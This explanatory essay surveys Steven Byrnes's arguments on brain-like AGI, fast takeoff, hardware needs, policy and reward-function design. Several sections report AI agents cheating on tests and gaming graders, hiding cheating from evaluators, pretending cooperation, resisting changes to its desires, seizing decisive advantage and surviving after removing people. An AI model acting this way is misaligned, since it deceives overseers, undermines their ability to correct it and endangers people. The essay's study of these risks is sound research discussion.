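Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, reports a colleague's claim that AI still lacks creativity because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström considers this moving the goalposts. That charge doesn't quite apply to Byrnes, who distinguished between solving problems and inventing concepts before the proof appeared. In June 2026 he had also written that he regretted using the word "plateau" in a 2023 post about LLMs, though he basically stood by the post. He compared LLMs to chess programs, which get better every year but will never take over the world. On this view, LLMs can improve without limit at some things and still always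 be bad at others that matter more.

This position is consistent with the proof but harder to test. Byrnes has written about parts of his case against LLMs in scattered posts, but says he has never published the whole case and doesn't plan to. Without a list of what LLMs will still be unable to do, supporters can say that each new success never required the missing ability.

### Paid projects and whole companies

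The Remote Labor Index is a test closer to ordinary work. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and the score is the share of results that people judge to be at least as good as a professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for the model.

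Freelance projects often have no single correct answer for a program to check, so this result counts against the idea that LLMs have improved only at mathematics and code. It also weakens any claim that they can't do practical work without constant help. But the best agent failed at most of the projects. A person had also defined each project in advance, and an agent can finish one without spending years learning a particular business.

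Byrnes attributes successes of this kind to how much LLMs have read. He calculates that a person reading 24 hours a day would need about a hundred years to read as much code as one large training collection contained. Someone who had done that could finish many eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new. The same may be true of freelance work, since LLMs have read about nearly every kind of project people do. This explanation is plausible, but it means that even a score of 100% might not change his mind.

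His own test is much harder. It requires an AI to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue unaided. None of the 2026 results comes close. The Riemann proof needed a mathematician to guide it, and the freelance projects needed clients to specify them.

But the company test has drawbacks as a guide to the near future. Hardly any individual could pass it. It would also give a late warning, because companies usually take years to grow that large. An LLM released in November 2026 could not have passed by December even if it had every necessary ability. Shorter tests would be more informative, such as whether an agent's work in an unfamiliar business keeps improving after several months, as a good employee's would.

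### Whether more RL makes LLMs more dangerous

If RL is what takes LLMs beyond human knowledge, it may also weaken the influence that makes them well behaved. Suppose developers train a program to play *Pac-Man* by copying people who always avoid harming the ghosts. If they then train it further to maximize its score, it will soon start eating the ghosts, because it learned to avoid harming them by copying people and the score doesn't reward that behavior.

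*Foom & Doom 2* applies this to LLMs. RL on checkable tasks rewards success by any means the checker accepts, which can include cheating. Byrnes describes an exchange rate between competence and trustworthiness, in which developers make a model more competent but its behavior less trustworthy. Better tests and supervision could reduce the loss of trustworthiness, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate it. He warns people who expect LLMs to reach superintelligence that getting there would take far more selection for competence and leave far less influence from human text.

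In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, expressed concern about the kind of AI that companies are already building. According to Forbes Australia's report *'Sock puppets'*, he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Byrnes has the same concern about brain-like AGI.

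Safety tests from early December 2026 suggest that the relationship is not so simple. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security startup Gray Swan reported how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

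Greater ability does not always come with more cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were among the most capable models available, and they had the two lowest cheating rates in the table. Developers' choices evidently matter a great deal, since even the two Google models had rates that differed by a factor of almost eight.

The rates don't show how much RL each model had, so they can't isolate RL's effect. They also cover only the cheating that Gray Swan could detect. A low rate could mean that a model has little tendency to cheat, or that its developers trained it specifically not to cheat in situations like these. It could also mean that the model recognized the test or hid its cheating well. Byrnes worries most about the last possibility, because rewards based on what supervisors can see don't distinguish between behaving well and not getting caught.

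The results count against the view that RL inevitably makes LLMs cheat openly, but they don't resolve his deeper worry. LLMs have moved closer to the design he fears in one way, because rewards now shape more of their behavior. But they still learn first from human text, and most don't change their weights during use. A developer who removed both differences would have a system much more like a brain-like AGI, and less reason to expect it to behave like the people whose writing trained earlier models.

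## The scenario of a sudden arrival, 2025

AI researchers call the transition from AI of modest importance to superintelligence "takeoff". The length of the takeoff determines how much warning people would get. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the takeoff of brain-like AGI would last between zero and two years, and that a small group with little money could start it.

The title refers to an older scenario, which Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to popularize, in which a small team builds a program that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. The program needs so little hardware that people called it a "brain in a box in a basement". "Foom" is the sudden growth, and "doom" is the human extinction that follows. Byrnes says most safety researchers now consider this scenario extremely unlikely or already refuted. He estimates that more than 95%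 of them expect smooth progress from LLMs to superintelligence. He doesn't expect LLMs to reach superintelligence, so he doesn't treat their gradual history as a guide to what comes next.

### The argument and its numbers

The argument has three premises:

1. There is a fairly simple learning algorithm that LLMs lack and that can reach AGI and then superintelligence.
2. Training an AI with this algorithm takes very little computing power, roughly what one consumer graphics card can supply.
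3. Once such an AI does something impressive that LLMs can't do, reaching superintelligence takes only another 0 to 30 person-years of research.

Byrnes concludes that takeoff would last 0 to 2 years, that superintelligence would probably appear before the new kind of AI was in wide use, and that tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train one. He presents these numbers as guesses.

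Byrnes counts the 30 person-years only from the point when the new kind of AI becomes clearly relevant to AGI, for example by contributing to safety research or opening up large new markets, so he isn't claiming that the algorithm will be easy to invent. LLMs passed that point long ago. He expects that just before brain-like AI reaches it, the field will look like probabilistic programming does today, with a few benchmark wins, some niche uses and some enthusiastic supporters, while nearly everyone else ignores it.

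He contrasts his estimate with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research. By his account, the same gap in that scenario is millions of person-years. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years, but a million person-years would take ten thousand researchers a century. On the larger estimate, a fast takeoff is possible only if AIs do most of the research.

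Byrnes's takeoff doesn't need AI to improve itself. He explains why with a rough formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = effort put into improving the AI ÷ difficulty of improving it

People who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs usually think that improving AI is hard and getting harder, but that research effort will grow even faster once AIs do the research. Byrnes thinks improving AI will be easy once someone has the right algorithm, so ordinary human effort will be enough. He agrees that AIs might take over the research and speed it up. But he thinks an AI that good at research would be just as good at everything else, so the most dangerous step would already have happened.

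The resulting superintelligence wouldn't know everything. It might have no idea what cryptocurrency was, for example. But after a day of reading and experimenting, which for such a fast thinker would be like months or years of study, it would understand the subject more deeply than any human expert.

### Why he expects so little work

Byrnes's main evidence for an undiscovered algorithm is the human cortex. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. Evolution changed the brain fairly little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. A commenter pointed out that hunter-gatherers already burned land and encouraged useful plants, so farming was less of a leap than it seems, though it is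 harder to make that argument about rockets.

Because one brain design can learn so many jobs, Byrnes thinks much of the work people expect to do on AI won't be necessary. A person can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot by practicing for a few hours. A commenter replied that people who expect AGI from LLMs believe much the same thing, since AIs could train themselves for new jobs. Byrnes answered that, to teach an AI to run a restaurant, he expects those people to propose collecting emails and files from many successful owners, or building a simulated restaurant to train it in. No human owner has ever learned the business that way, and such projects can be slow, expensive or impossible.

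AlphaZero illustrates why Byrnes expects most of the work to come before anyone is impressed. LLMs became useful early because they could imitate people. AlphaZero started with random moves and had to learn to play as well as a skilled player, but then needed very little extra work to far surpass any human. Byrnes thinks anything that could stop a brain-like AI short of superintelligence would also stop it from using language or doing valuable intellectual work. Once it could do those things, programmers could give it more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or make copies that share what they learn.

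He also expects help from existing neuroscience. Researchers have published something like 100,000 papers on the minute details of how the brain works, but without a general theory, nobody knows how to use most of them. If someone found the broad outline of that theory, engineers who got stuck could look up how the brain handles the problem.

Finally, Byrnes challenges people who expect a slow takeoff to name a bottleneck that would let a brain-like AI do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one. That is only modest evidence that none exists, because nobody has built the system and unfamiliar technology often has problems that nobody predicted.

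### Would one graphics card be enough?

Byrnes defends his hardware estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gives a 75% chance that one good gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AGI at human speed. By AGI he means here a system as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann.

The estimate applies about three years after the method becomes widely known, when people have had time to make it efficient. In the 2025 scenario, superintelligence might arrive before then. Byrnes expects researchers to find the easy efficiency improvements earlier, while the algorithm still seems unimportant, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run that a few months of programming could shorten.

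He starts from the brain's 10^14 synapses, which each pass on somewhere between 0.1 and 1 signal per second. If a computer needs one operation per signal, the upper end of that range gives:

10^14 synapses × 1 signal per second × 1 FLOP per signal = 10^14 FLOP per second

This is a tenth of Cotra's figure for the brain, and the card can perform about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second. Byrnes thinks the real requirement is perhaps 100 times lower, though he says he is giving that number without justification. He expects some saving because programmers could write the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating the neurons that run it. For comparison, the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing it perfectly on a PC took about 3 gigahertz, a thousand times as much, but in the 1990s people were already playing its games on 25-megahertz PCs with programs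 that imitated it less exactly.

The memory requirement is harder to meet. If each of the 10^14 synapses needs one byte, an AGI would need 100 terabytes, but the card holds only 24 gigabytes. A commenter who designs AI hardware assumed somewhat fewer synapses and got 68 terabytes. He estimated that a suitable computer would need 960 data-center processors and cost perhaps $50 million, and noted that a large AI company could easily afford it.

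Byrnes replies that the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests. He guesses that engineers could compress the language model GPT-3 to about 100 gigabytes, and that it would still contain a hundred times as much knowledge as any person has about such things as vocabulary, insects and celebrities. A person's share of such knowledge would then take up about 1 gigabyte. He thinks it occupies about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. That is also about how much someone would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years.

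This leaves only about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes attributes part of the gap to repetition. Hundreds of thousands of small patches of visual cortex must each learn to detect edges in their own part of the view, while a computer could store one edge detector and use it everywhere. The hardware designer objected that processors working in parallel would each need their own copy, so the saving would be smaller than it looks.

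In June 2024, Byrnes raised his limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. He didn't think this changed his conclusion much. But 100 gigabytes would no longer fit on the card:

| Memory the AGI needs | RTX 4090 cards needed to hold it | Time for one card to read through that much memory once |
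| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 gigabytes | 1 | 0.01 seconds |
| 100 gigabytes | 5 | 0.1 seconds |
| 100 terabytes | about 4,200 | 100 seconds |

The last column assumes the card's actual reading speed of about 1,000 gigabytes per second. Byrnes doubts that a brain consults all its memories for every thought. People often need a hint before they notice that a painting looks like a drawing they once saw, which suggests that most memories go unused until something prompts their recall.

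Jacob Cannell thinks Byrnes is wrong to count storage, because compressing stored information often means doing more calculation each time it is used. A brain squeezed into 10 gigabytes might therefore be very slow. Cannell estimated that a model with as many synapses as the brain would need about 100 of these cards to run at full speed, because a single card can't fetch data quickly enough. Byrnes answered that GPT-3 seemed to get about ten times as much thinking out of each operation as the brain's language areas do, the opposite of what he would expect if all those synapses were there to save calculation. Cannell made the same comparison with different assumptions and found the two roughly equal. He added that the brain learns from perhaps a hundredth as much text, and thought its extra synapses made this possible.

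Byrnes can't easily set that point aside, because a brain-like AGI has to learn from limited experience. In 2024 he accepted that a learner needs much more capacity than it takes to store the knowledge it ends up with, since it has to keep track of huge numbers of possible ideas, most of them wrong. He thinks this matters less than 1% of the time in a running system, and that clever programmers could work around it. His case for a small memory is therefore stronger for running an AGI than for training one from scratch, and the 2025 scenario needs both.

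He estimates the computation needed for training from the computation needed for running, using people as a guide. Raising someone to the age of 20 takes only about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of that person's work as an adult. One estimate based on LLMs put the same ratio at several hundred million. *Foom & Doom 1* guesses that training a brain-like AGI would take a thousandth of the computation behind GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. One RTX 4090 would take more than seven years at the speed Byrnes gives for it, or about eight months at the highest speed Cannell gives. Ten of the leading data-center chips of 2023 could do it in roughly three weeks. This is closer to what Byrnes expects, which is that researchers will use about ten such chips and finish in a couple of weeks. "One graphics card" is a rough measure of how little hardware he thinks is necessary, not a prediction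 about how anyone will train the first AGI.

Nobody can settle how many processors would be needed until the algorithm is known. Even the critics' estimates, which range from a hundred to a few thousand, are a small fraction of the number in the largest data centers. If the critics are right, the builder would be a company with millions of dollars rather than a hobbyist.

### Whether weaker versions would come first

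Christiano has long argued that before a technology works very well, people build versions that work less well but are still worth using. He expected the world economy to double over four years before it doubled in one, so he thought everyone would notice AI transforming the world well before superintelligence.

A commenter applied this argument to brain-like AGI. The first developers to find part of the brain's method might need a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime involves. A company with a huge data center could train such a system anyway, combine it with LLMs, and use it to automate much of AI research. The commenter expected this to happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Closing the efficiency gap would take time, so it could plausibly be the bottleneck that Byrnes couldn't find. Byrnes had put a similar possibility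 at the top of his list of reasons why his hardware estimate might be wrong, which was that researchers might miss one of the brain's important principles and make up for it with brute force.

Another commenter argued that evolution keeps a change only if it helps right away, so the brain's method might consist of some twenty innovations that were each useful on their own. Researchers could find a few of them, build something like a weak AGI, and then work for years on the rest. Byrnes replied that a brain-like AI with missing parts would work, but not well enough to do anything LLMs can't already do, so nobody would be impressed until it was almost finished. A third commenter supported Byrnes with the example of a steam engine. Inventors developed it through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the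 last piece is added.

The critics also suggested that developers could make early versions more useful by mixing the new algorithm with imitation of human text. Byrnes doubted this would help, because he thinks people would understand less if they automatically repeated what they heard. But his argument is about people, and developers can combine methods in ways that never evolved. They would also have strong commercial reasons to try.

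Both sides cited Go. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to better than the best in about 25 hours. The first commenter estimated that a program needs 30 to 300 times as much computation to play far better than any human as it does to match a skilled one. He also noted that Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the range of human ability. Byrnes compared the programs before AlphaGo to LLMs, and AlphaGo and its successors to the new kind of AI. The commenter answered that, if the comparison held, LLMs would automate a large share of human work before anything replaced them.

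If someone needed 300 times as much computation, the delay would depend on how much they were already using. Someone using one graphics card could rent 300, but someone who already needed one of the world's largest data centers might have to wait years for more chips. So the premise about research effort is much more plausible if the premise about hardware is true.

Other commenters thought Byrnes underestimated the brain's complexity, some of which may not be written in the genes. He answered that whatever the genes do specify must fit in about 25,000 of them, which also have to describe hair follicles and everything else in the body. But a short description doesn't guarantee quick development. The first commenter guessed that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet developing one took many years of research.

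### What the history of LLMs suggests

Byrnes took up that comparison in February 2026, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which describes two views of machine learning. On the first view, people who try something new quickly get close to the best efficiency that their hardware and data allow. On the second, efficiency improves by many factors of ten, but only through thousands of person-years of small discoveries. If the second view holds for brain-like AGI, the earliest versions would be very inefficient and takeoff would be slow. Byrnes leans toward the first view.

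Published estimates seem to favor the second. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold each year. Byrnes thinks both figures are misleading. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements in the learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better training data and to fitting programs to particular chips, which has a limit because no program can use more than 100% of a chip. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice, once as better algorithms and once as better hardware.

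His test case is nanochat, a small language model that performs about as well as GPT-2 did in 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, a reduction of about 600 times. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

He chose these factors to show that his account could fit the total, so they don't confirm it. He also points out that he has never trained an LLM.

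He relies heavily on experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed or replaced modern components of a small model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the components they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. From other studies, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10.

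Most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers. In small experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The other change was a correction to how developers divided computation between larger models and more data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that these two changes explain 88% of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their largest models had only 29 million weights, so the figures for large training runs are extrapolations.

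These results partly support Byrnes, because if two big ideas produced most of the gains, the long series of small discoveries mattered less than people thought. But they also suggest that good algorithms need scale to give much benefit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports an estimate that efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 when training runs grew as they did historically, but only 155-fold when runs were held at 10^18 FLOP. A researcher who tested an excellent idea on a few graphics cards might therefore see almost no advantage.

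That could delay the discovery of a brain-like algorithm and favor companies that can afford large experiments. It could also make the arrival more sudden, since an algorithm that looked ordinary in small tests might turn out to be far better the first time someone ran it at a larger scale. That scale need not be enormous, since Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10^22 FLOP is 20,000 times the compute of the small runs in that comparison but a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

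Byrnes doesn't consider the history of LLMs strong evidence either way. Other fields may differ from LLMs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to match one well-known system fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Byrnes argues that brain-like AGI would improve faster than LLMs did in any case, because it wouldn't depend on collecting better data and its training runs would be small enough to repeat often. The second reason assumes that the hardware estimate is correct.

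### What would follow for policy

Many proposals for controlling AI rely on the fact that training a leading LLM takes a vast data center, which is hard to hide. If Byrnes is right, knowing where every large data center was and what it was running would make a government only a little safer. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would need about a fiftieth of that, so its makers could train it without breaking the limit.

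The same agreement would also restrict research on AI algorithms, a step its drafters call controversial and normally a bad idea. Forethought argues that the restriction is less necessary than they thought, because algorithms have improved slowly in training runs of a fixed size. That conclusion is reasonable for LLMs, but it could be badly wrong for an algorithm that already worked in training runs below the limit when it was first developed. Byrnes has little hope of regulating research either. He thinks AGI will come through the work of people who experiment with small models and post their results online, and that discussing laws to stop them is a waste of time. He notes that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and the restrictions turned out to be unconstitutional.

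He worries that public campaigns against AI could even help those researchers. Most campaigns are about LLMs, so someone trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful can sincerely present the work as a safer alternative. He says nearly everyone he can think of who does this kind of research already describes it with words like "controllability" or "robustness".

Developers of brain-like AI would also have little time to test it. LLM developers learn a lot from watching millions of people use their products, but Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive while the developers of brain-like AI are still exploring what they have built. Because the AI would keep learning, any test results would quickly go out of date. A group with a large lead and excellent secrecy could choose to slow down, but he expects this to add months at best.

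Many safety researchers hope that AIs will help solve alignment. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI good enough to help could also invent superintelligence, and would find that easier because its makers would already be close to it. He doesn't object to using LLMs for safety research, but in 2025 he expected them to remain tools comparable to a search engine or a programming library. That comparison has looked dated since November 2026, when Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. If LLMs can do serious research, they could contribute to alignment before brain-like AGI exists, but they could also help someone find the algorithm for it sooner.

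Byrnes expects one AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could defeat all its rivals if it chose to. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has argued that people should try to prevent any AI from reaching that position. One proposal is to let many weaker, well-behaved AIs take the opportunities for gaining power before a dangerous one can. Byrnes replies that even after five years of ordinary AGIs all over the world, a superintelligence would still have opportunities to gain power, because it could outbid or overpower those AGIs. He also thinks that dividing the change into three or five steps wouldn't help, because at least one step would still be large enough to put a single AI far ahead.

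The hardware estimate also affects whether an AGI could survive after getting rid of people, who run the power stations and chip factories it depends on. Byrnes thinks that a single AGI with a solar panel and one robot could build a second robot from salvaged car parts, then more, until it had rebuilt an industry. He concedes that this would not work if controlling each robot took 10,000 high-end processors.

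### If only some of the premises hold

All of these consequences depend on there being an algorithm much better than those behind LLMs, and on nobody reaching superintelligence with LLMs first. If both are true, the outcome depends on how much hardware the algorithm needs and how much work remains once it becomes impressive:

| | Little work remains | Years of work remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few graphics cards are enough | Little warning, and a great many possible builders | Time to study weaker systems, but too many builders to monitor |
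| Training takes a large data center | Little warning, but only a few organizations to watch | Gradual progress at a few organizations, as with LLMs |

Byrnes expects the top left outcome, and his main critics expect something closer to the bottom right. The critics' memory calculations fall between the two rows, because a thousand processors would be too expensive for most people but easy to miss among the world's data centers.

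Rules for large data centers would be most valuable if training needed a lot of hardware, but even then they might only delay the spread of AGI. Byrnes expects the weights of a trained AGI to leak eventually. Anyone who obtained them could modify the system with far less computing power than it took to train. If the system could run on a gaming PC, nobody could find all the copies.

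## Attempts to design safe motives, 2022 to 2026

If brain-like AGI could arrive with little warning, its developers would need to know beforehand how to give it safe motives. Byrnes imagines a team that has discovered how the cortex learns and has a powerful, ruthless AGI in its laboratory. The team asks him what to write in the reward function, and he doesn't yet have an answer he trusts. *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, describes two kinds of plan he has had in mind since at least 2022. He thinks both have severe problems that may or may not be solvable.

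In *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post of his series, he calls the results "controlled AGI" and "social-instinct AGI". Designers of a controlled AGI would decide what it should want, such as a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and build it to want that. Designers of a social-instinct AGI would give it innate drives like those behind human compassion and morality, then let its goals develop through experience. They wouldn't know exactly what it wanted, so their confidence in it would have to come from understanding how its goals had formed.

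Byrnes is more hopeful about social instincts, because some humans turn out wise and kind, while nature has no example of a controlled AGI. He recommends studying both approaches, partly because they could be combined. Designers might use control techniques to debug a social-instinct AGI, or add social drives to a controlled one as protection against unexpected behavior.

### Planting a goal

Byrnes described a version of the controlled approach in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023). The AGI would first learn about the world, so that it had a concept such as "human flourishing". Programmers would then find that concept inside the system and edit the AGI's estimates of value so that it strongly wanted people to flourish. They would also change its learning algorithm so that this desire could never fade and no other desire could become as strong.

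Byrnes doesn't expect the AGI to cheat by convincing itself that people are already flourishing, because he thinks it would judge that idea by what it currently cares about. Similarly, if a villain threatened to blow up the moon, someone who loved the moon wouldn't be content to tape a paper circle to the ceiling and call it "the moon". It is harder to know whether the programmers have found the right concept, since the activity they found might instead represent a person saying the words "human flourishing" in a video.

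Even an AGI that starts out motivated by the right concept might not stay that way. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes a concept as a loose bundle of associations that change with learning and can conflict in new situations. In his example, a helpful AGI must decide whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. A person facing a new question like this would think about it from several angles and notice how each one felt, relying on innate social drives. The AGI would have no such drives, so it might form a preference almost at random, or replace its old concept with new ones it didn't care about.

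Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because "flourishing" partly means "good", so when they judge whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they use their whole moral sense without noticing. A commenter replied that models such as Claude already reason well about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions from human text and later training. Byrnes had already noted that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so such cases are less new to an LLM than they seem. A brain-like AGI could read the same text, but on his account it would learn what people value without coming to value it.

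### What interpretability could contribute

To find and edit a concept in a trained system, programmers would need interpretability, which means working out what the system's internal activity represents. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes gives four reasons to doubt that interpretability would make brain-like AGI safe by itself. Some people have told him it would, since developers could read the AGI's plans.

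Some of what an AGI learned might be impossible to describe, much as a charismatic salesperson relies on thousands of habits that nobody could easily put into words. Even if researchers could explain any one item in the AGI's world-model after careful study, they would have millions to get through. The AGI would also keep learning, so they would have to pause it repeatedly to check what had changed. Meanwhile, a less careful company could overtake them by running its own AGI without these pauses.

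These are good reasons not to rely on reading everything an AGI knows, but they are weaker objections to finding a few important concepts. Byrnes supports interpretability as one part of a plan. For a social-instinct AGI, he leans toward letting the system watch a lot of video of people, finding the concepts of human emotions it has formed, and connecting them to its reward function. Continual learning would still be a problem, because those connections could become outdated as the AGI's understanding changed.

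### The case for studying reward functions

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes called for more people to work on designing reward functions. A reward function may be a tiny part of a program and still have an enormous effect on its behavior. If programmers rewarded AlphaZero for losing at the board game Reversi instead of winning, the same learning algorithm would make it extremely good at losing.

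Byrnes says a 300-page textbook on RL will probably have a few paragraphs on what to reward, and nearly all the rest will be about how to maximize reward. He sees the same imbalance in the neuroscience that AI researchers draw on. Neuroscientists in this area study how rewards change the cortex and striatum, but hardly any of them study the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks supply the rewards. Existing ideas about what to reward include curiosity drives, extra rewards for intermediate steps, and methods for inferring what people want from how they act. He would like dozens more. He hopes that when developers of brain-like AGI can no longer fix its behavior by trial and error, they will find published reward functions that work.

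In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it doesn't depend on what the system is thinking, which is true of most existing ones. He argues that a powerful system trained with one will eventually pretend to be cooperative, because it can avoid a penalty for lying by never getting caught as well as by being honest. A reward that depended on the system's thoughts might also penalize undetected lies, just as people can feel guilty about a lie that nobody else will ever discover.

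Making rewards depend on a system's thoughts isn't enough to make it care about anyone. A curiosity drive works this way and doesn't have that effect. Byrnes therefore looks to human social drives for a more useful example.

### How innate circuits could produce compassion

His theory of social drives has to explain how a fixed circuit can respond to a thought like "my friend is sad", when no gene can specify which neurons will represent the friend. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes a solution that starts with simple brainstem detectors for faces, human voices, the way people walk and some kinds of touch. Together, these detectors produce a signal that means roughly "I am thinking about another person".

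A short-term predictor learns which thoughts tend to accompany this signal. It learns only when the innate detectors find a person nearby, but it keeps predicting when nobody is there, so a memory of an absent friend can also trigger the signal.

The Steering Subsystem also needs to know what the friend is feeling. Byrnes suggests that imagining someone else's emotion briefly activates some of the same predictions as having that emotion. If the signal for another person is active at the same time, a fixed circuit can treat the emotion as belonging to someone else. Whether the other person's pleasure then feels good or bad depends on whether the brain regards them as a friend or an enemy. This gives four kinds of reward:

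| | The other person's feelings in general | The other person's feelings about oneself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend or admired person | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: their admiration feels good and their contempt feels bad |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: making them angry feels good |

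The predictor's position before the reward is important, and Byrnes uses a spider to explain why. Genes can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one that a person only knows is behind the sofa. If only the detector could trigger displeasure, people would learn to avoid it by closing their eyes. With a predictor before the reward, believing that the spider is there can be unpleasant in itself. Likewise, people can feel bad about a friend's illness without seeing the friend.

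Byrnes tests this idea with an imaginary offer from an all-powerful being. If he presses a button, his spouse gets a small bubble tea, but the being vaporizes a distant planet with billions of peaceful aliens. Nobody will ever find out. He would refuse, because the thought of killing them is unpleasant in itself. An AGI with a behaviorist reward would feel no such displeasure, so it could gradually learn that it can gain reward by harming others in secret.

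Approval Reward can also work without an audience. People can get a small reward immediately by imagining how they would look to someone they admire. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day. He thinks this is the source of pride, and that pride can lead someone to be honest for its own sake.

Experiments support only part of this account, chiefly the claim that certain cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus control aggression and social behavior. The general signal for another person, the switch between friend and enemy, and the predictor that learns only in company are Byrnes's hypotheses. He calls his work on them "armchair hypothesizing" and says it needs maps of the brain's wiring and other experimental data. His everyday examples fit the theory, but many would also fit a theory that gives culture a larger role.

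### Changing desires too much or too little

Byrnes once thought the pause in the predictor's learning explained much of why people stay kind when nobody is watching. The idea was part of his attempt to work out how much experience should change an AGI's desires.

He distinguishes learning that changes beliefs, such as hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, from learning that changes desires, such as trying a new hobby and loving it. A brain-like AGI would have to keep learning facts, but its programmers could slow or stop changes to its desires.

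If an AGI's desires kept changing, they would fit the reward function more and more closely, including any mistakes in it. Byrnes calls this "over-sculpting". If the programmers stopped the changes, the AGI would keep whatever desires it happened to have by then, and those desires might come to mean something different as its understanding of the world changed. Byrnes calls this "under-sculpting". Planting a goal and protecting it from change is an extreme case of under-sculpting.

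Machine learning developers commonly address a similar problem by stopping training before a model begins to fit accidental details in its data, on the assumption that it learns the general pattern first. Byrnes doubts that this would work for motives. An AGI would probably learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people get annoyed right after they catch it. Stopping training at that point would preserve the wrong motive.

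An AGI might also prevent changes to its own desires, as people do when they avoid addictive drugs. This would be good if the AGI already had the desires its programmers wanted, and bad if they still needed to correct it.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says he repeatedly rejected one approach because it changed desires too much and the next because it changed them too little. He now mostly favors letting desires keep changing, since human desires do. He also corrects his earlier view of the predictor. Pausing changes doesn't make anyone kind, but it can leave someone with a phobia, because a person who always avoids spiders never learns that most are harmless. In the distant planet case, he now thinks what matters is that the reward responds to the belief that the aliens are happy. This makes choosing the right reward function even more important.

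### Cruelty and the limits of sympathy

Social instincts haven't made humans reliably kind. One commenter pointed out that for most of history, almost nobody objected to slavery, even though many people saw slaves suffer every day. The commenter added that few people today object morally to eating meat, despite the suffering it causes animals. The commenter thought that much of morality comes from culture and from reasoning that extends our first intuitions, as when utilitarian philosophers argued for concern with everyone's welfare.

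This is a serious objection to the example of the aliens, because Byrnes's refusal to press the button may owe as much to his culture as to his innate drives. His theory does allow for indifference and cruelty. He thinks the innate detectors reliably produce concern for family members and reliably don't for bacteria, with many uncertain cases in between. People can also avoid feeling sympathy when it would be unpleasant or inconvenient. But if so much depends on culture and motivation, designers who copied the drives still wouldn't know whom an AGI would end up caring about.

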